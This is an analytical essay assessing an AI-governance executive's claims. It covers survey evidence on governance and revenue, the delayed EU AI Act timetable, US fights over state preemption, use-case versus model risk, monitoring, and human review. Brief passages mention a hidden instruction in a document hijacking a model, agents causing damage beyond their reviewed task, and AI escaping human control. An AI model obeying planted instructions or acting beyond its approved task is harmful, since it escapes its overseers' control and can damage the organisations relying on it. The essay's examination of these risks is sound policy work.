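It may have been an early 2023 Gartner survey of 200 IT and data leaders. *The Future of AI Governance* (Winks, 2024), an article for the data-software company Atlan, reports that 12% of them had a dedicated framework and 55% had none. If Kierce's figures come from this survey, they must describe a wider group than the 12%, because 12% of 200 is 24 people and no whole number out of 24 rounds to 30%. Another candidate is a short report from Gartner's Peer Community on the benefits and challenges of governance frameworks, which the software vendor Monitaur offers on its website. Neither vendor gives the 46% or the 30%.

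The figures as Kierce gave them don't show that governance raised revenue, because they cover only companies with a governance framework. If 46 of every 100 companies without one also grew, the framework may have made no difference. Growing companies can also more easily afford a governance team, so growth may have led to governance. The survey may instead have asked managers whether governance had raised revenue, which would be more relevant, but their answers would still be opinions.

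Newer surveys do compare companies. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees and found that those regularly auditing and assessing their AI systems were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI. That ratio could describe a rise from 20% to 60% or from 2% to 6%, a difference that would matter to a company deciding what to spend. The result closest to Kierce's business, reported by APMdigest, is that organisations investing in outside vendors' governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value.

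Such ratios are hard to interpret. In the same survey, organisations that extended generative AI beyond low-risk, trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. Wider use may have produced the value, but companies also tend to extend a tool because it already works. Regular audits could also follow success, if a company starts auditing a system only once it matters to the business.

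The consultancy EY found a similar pattern, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Respondents with real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely to see better revenue growth and 65% more likely to see better cost savings. EY described the link as a correlation. The surveys support Kierce's claim more than his own figures did, but a proper test would follow similar companies that started regular assessments at different times and compare them over several years.

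### What the law requires now

In 2024 Kierce said that the EU AI Act was "around the corner" and that companies which put off governance would risk paying more to retrofit it. The Act became law that summer, but the EU has since postponed the duties that matter most to a company using AI to hire or lend. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, sets out the current timetable:

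| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, including one on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
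| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules were originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act those standards cover. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

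This weakens Kierce's warning about retrofitting. A bank that built controls for its recruitment software in 2024, without the standards, may have to rework them, while a bank that waited has not yet missed a high-risk deadline. But if the second bank has meanwhile adopted two hundred AI tools without recording who approved them, someone will have to reconstruct those decisions before December 2027.

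National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. If she is right, pressure for another amendment may build before the high-risk rules apply, and companies can't be sure the present dates will hold.

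In the United States, the dispute is over who may regulate AI. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an article on the small explainer site Addicting Info, reported in late October 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, that states had written their own, and that the White House wanted to stop them. Colorado's law was being fought over in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

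In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft compromise bill in Congress that would block some state laws for three years. The block would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so a hospital or insurer might still have to follow state rules on how it uses AI built by someone else. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though she thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

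Kierce responds to this kind of uncertainty by building around the duties that many laws share. For example, a bank that uses AI to rank job applicants in Europe and several American states will probably need to know that the tool exists, have someone responsible for it, test it for bias and keep the results, whatever each law finally says. If the bank does this now, little of the work will be wasted when a date changes in Brussels or a court rules in Colorado.

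The approach is sensible, but the bank would still need a lawyer where the laws differ. One law may require a notice to rejected applicants, while another requires a filing with a regulator. Two laws may also define a high-risk system differently. A shared set of controls also can't make a prohibited use legal. The savings are uncertain too. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, but this is only a forecast.

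Kierce gave the institute no argument for his third reason, that governing AI is the right thing to do. This reason matters most where the other two don't apply, such as when a company profits from a tool that treats some people unfairly but that no AI law covers. He believes most companies mean well, but good intentions may weaken when fixing the problem is expensive.

### Whether the use matters more than the model

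Kierce told CHAI that "risk often depends more on the use case than the model" and that people wrongly think governance is mostly about models. He contrasted recording an internal call with recording a patient's conversation with a doctor. The same software may do both, and a reviewer who looked only at the model would give both uses the same risk score.

The AI Act follows similar logic. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan among its examples of high-risk uses.

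But the Act regulates general-purpose models as well as uses. It regulates these models "according to their capabilities", as the European Parliament's briefing puts it, in a separate chapter with duties for their developers. Some risks arise while a developer is building a model, before any customer has chosen a use. The model may have learned a prejudice from its training data, or have a security weakness that lets a hidden instruction in a document take control of it. The customer usually can't see how the model was trained and can't repair it.

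Such a flaw also affects every use of the model. Suppose a hospital has approved forty uses of one model, each with a low risk score, and an update makes the model occasionally drop the word "not" from its summaries. All forty uses now have the same fault. A committee that judged them one by one would have had no reason to consider this, and the hospital's total risk is much higher than any single score reflects. With an inventory of which model each use depends on, the hospital would at least know where to look.

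Kierce allows for this by saying "often". His difficulty in judging the risks of different models led to Trustible's transparency ratings. His claim is strongest when an organisation has already chosen a model and must decide where to allow it. It is weaker when the organisation is choosing between models, or when the model runs an agent that can send messages or change files, because an agent may do damage outside the task that the committee reviewed.

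### Getting started, and "Year Two"

Kierce's first piece of advice to health organisations in the CHAI interview was to see governance as an "enabler", not a bottleneck. He said that organisations with structured governance often deploy dramatically more use cases, but he gave no figures. This claim is more modest than his 2024 argument about revenue, since a company can deploy many tools without earning anything from them.

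He then advised each organisation to define what "trust" means for it, because the answer may differ between a hospital, an insurer and a medical device maker. A hospital might decide to trust a note-taking tool only if doctors find no more than a set number of serious errors in a trial, which gives the committee a standard it can test. But an organisation could pick a definition that suits itself. An insurer might call its claims software trustworthy because it is fast and consistent, while a patient whose claim it wrongly rejects would care more about how easily a person can reverse the decision.

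Kierce also favours committees with members from several teams, because expertise is uneven and people learn from one another. On a hospital committee, a nurse may know that staff paste the tool's notes straight into patient records, and a security engineer may know that the supplier keeps the recordings, but neither may realise that the other needs this information.

In another interview from these years, Kierce used the term "Year Two" for governance that consists of continuous monitoring, incident handling and named owners. The three depend on each other. If the note-taking tool starts leaving out allergies, the hospital finds out through monitoring, perhaps by having a pharmacist compare a sample of notes with the recordings each week. Incident handling covers who can switch the tool off, who checks the notes already on file, and who tells the patients. Without a named owner, the pharmacist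 may send her findings to a manager who no longer works there.

Approving a tool in its first year isn't enough, because both the tool and the way people use it change afterwards. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that governance requires "ongoing monitoring and feedback", which seems to conflict with his later remark that the challenge isn't monitoring models in production. The two statements are consistent if he meant that organisations find it easier to collect technical readings, such as response times and error rates, than to decide what to do about them. In its 2026 advice to buyers, Gartner goes further and says a governance platform must enforce policies automatically while AI systems are running.

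### Human reviewers and the human alternative

Many organisations plan to control AI errors by having a person check the output. Kierce objects that the people who test a tool first are usually those who understand AI best. A hospital's innovation team knows how to spot an invented symptom and when to distrust a fluent summary, but the doctors and nurses who get the tool later may not, so he wants them trained.

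Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 40 of every 1,000 notes. If the innovation team catches 36 of them, four get through, and the trial looks like a success. If ordinary staff catch only half, 20 get through, five times as many with the same tool. A hospital should therefore test the tool with the people who will use it. Training can narrow the gap but may not close it, because a doctor with thirty notes to sign at the end of a shift can miss errors that she knows how to spot.

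Kierce also argues that organisations should think as much about AI's benefits as about its risks, as bioethicists weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. In some cases, he told CHAI, "the marginal risk of AI may actually be lower than the human alternative". Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds or removes compared with not using it. If doctors writing from memory make serious errors in 30 of every 1,000 notes, and an AI tool leaves serious errors in only 20 after checking, a committee that rejected the tool for making errors would be choosing the worse option.

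The comparison is fair only if the hospital has measured errors by both its staff and the software, and many organisations may never have counted their staff's. The kinds of error also differ, since a tired doctor may forget a detail, while the software may invent a plausible one that nobody thinks to question. Kierce acknowledged part of the difficulty when he said that the science of measuring AI risk is still developing, citing the example of how much hallucination is acceptable in medicine. A tool that makes fewer errors overall but more with patients who have strong accents would still look better on total errors. Bioethicists would also ask whether the tool was fair to those patients and whether they had agreed to its use.

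### Which risks he discusses

Kierce's 2024 and CHAI interviews mostly cover risks that arise when an organisation uses AI in its ordinary work. In 2024 he spoke about bias and discrimination, copyright, toxic output, personal data and the cost of complying late. In the CHAI interview, he and Gamino-Cheong discussed hallucinations, over-reliance on AI, privacy, security and unexplained changes between model versions.

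Neither interview covers criminals using AI for fraud or cyberattacks, AI helping people make weapons, AI systems escaping human control, job losses, or the concentration of power in a few AI companies. The interviewers did not ask about these subjects, so the omissions are not evidence of Kierce's views on them. A hospital committee could not settle most of them by approving or rejecting a tool, although it can limit what an AI agent has permission to do.
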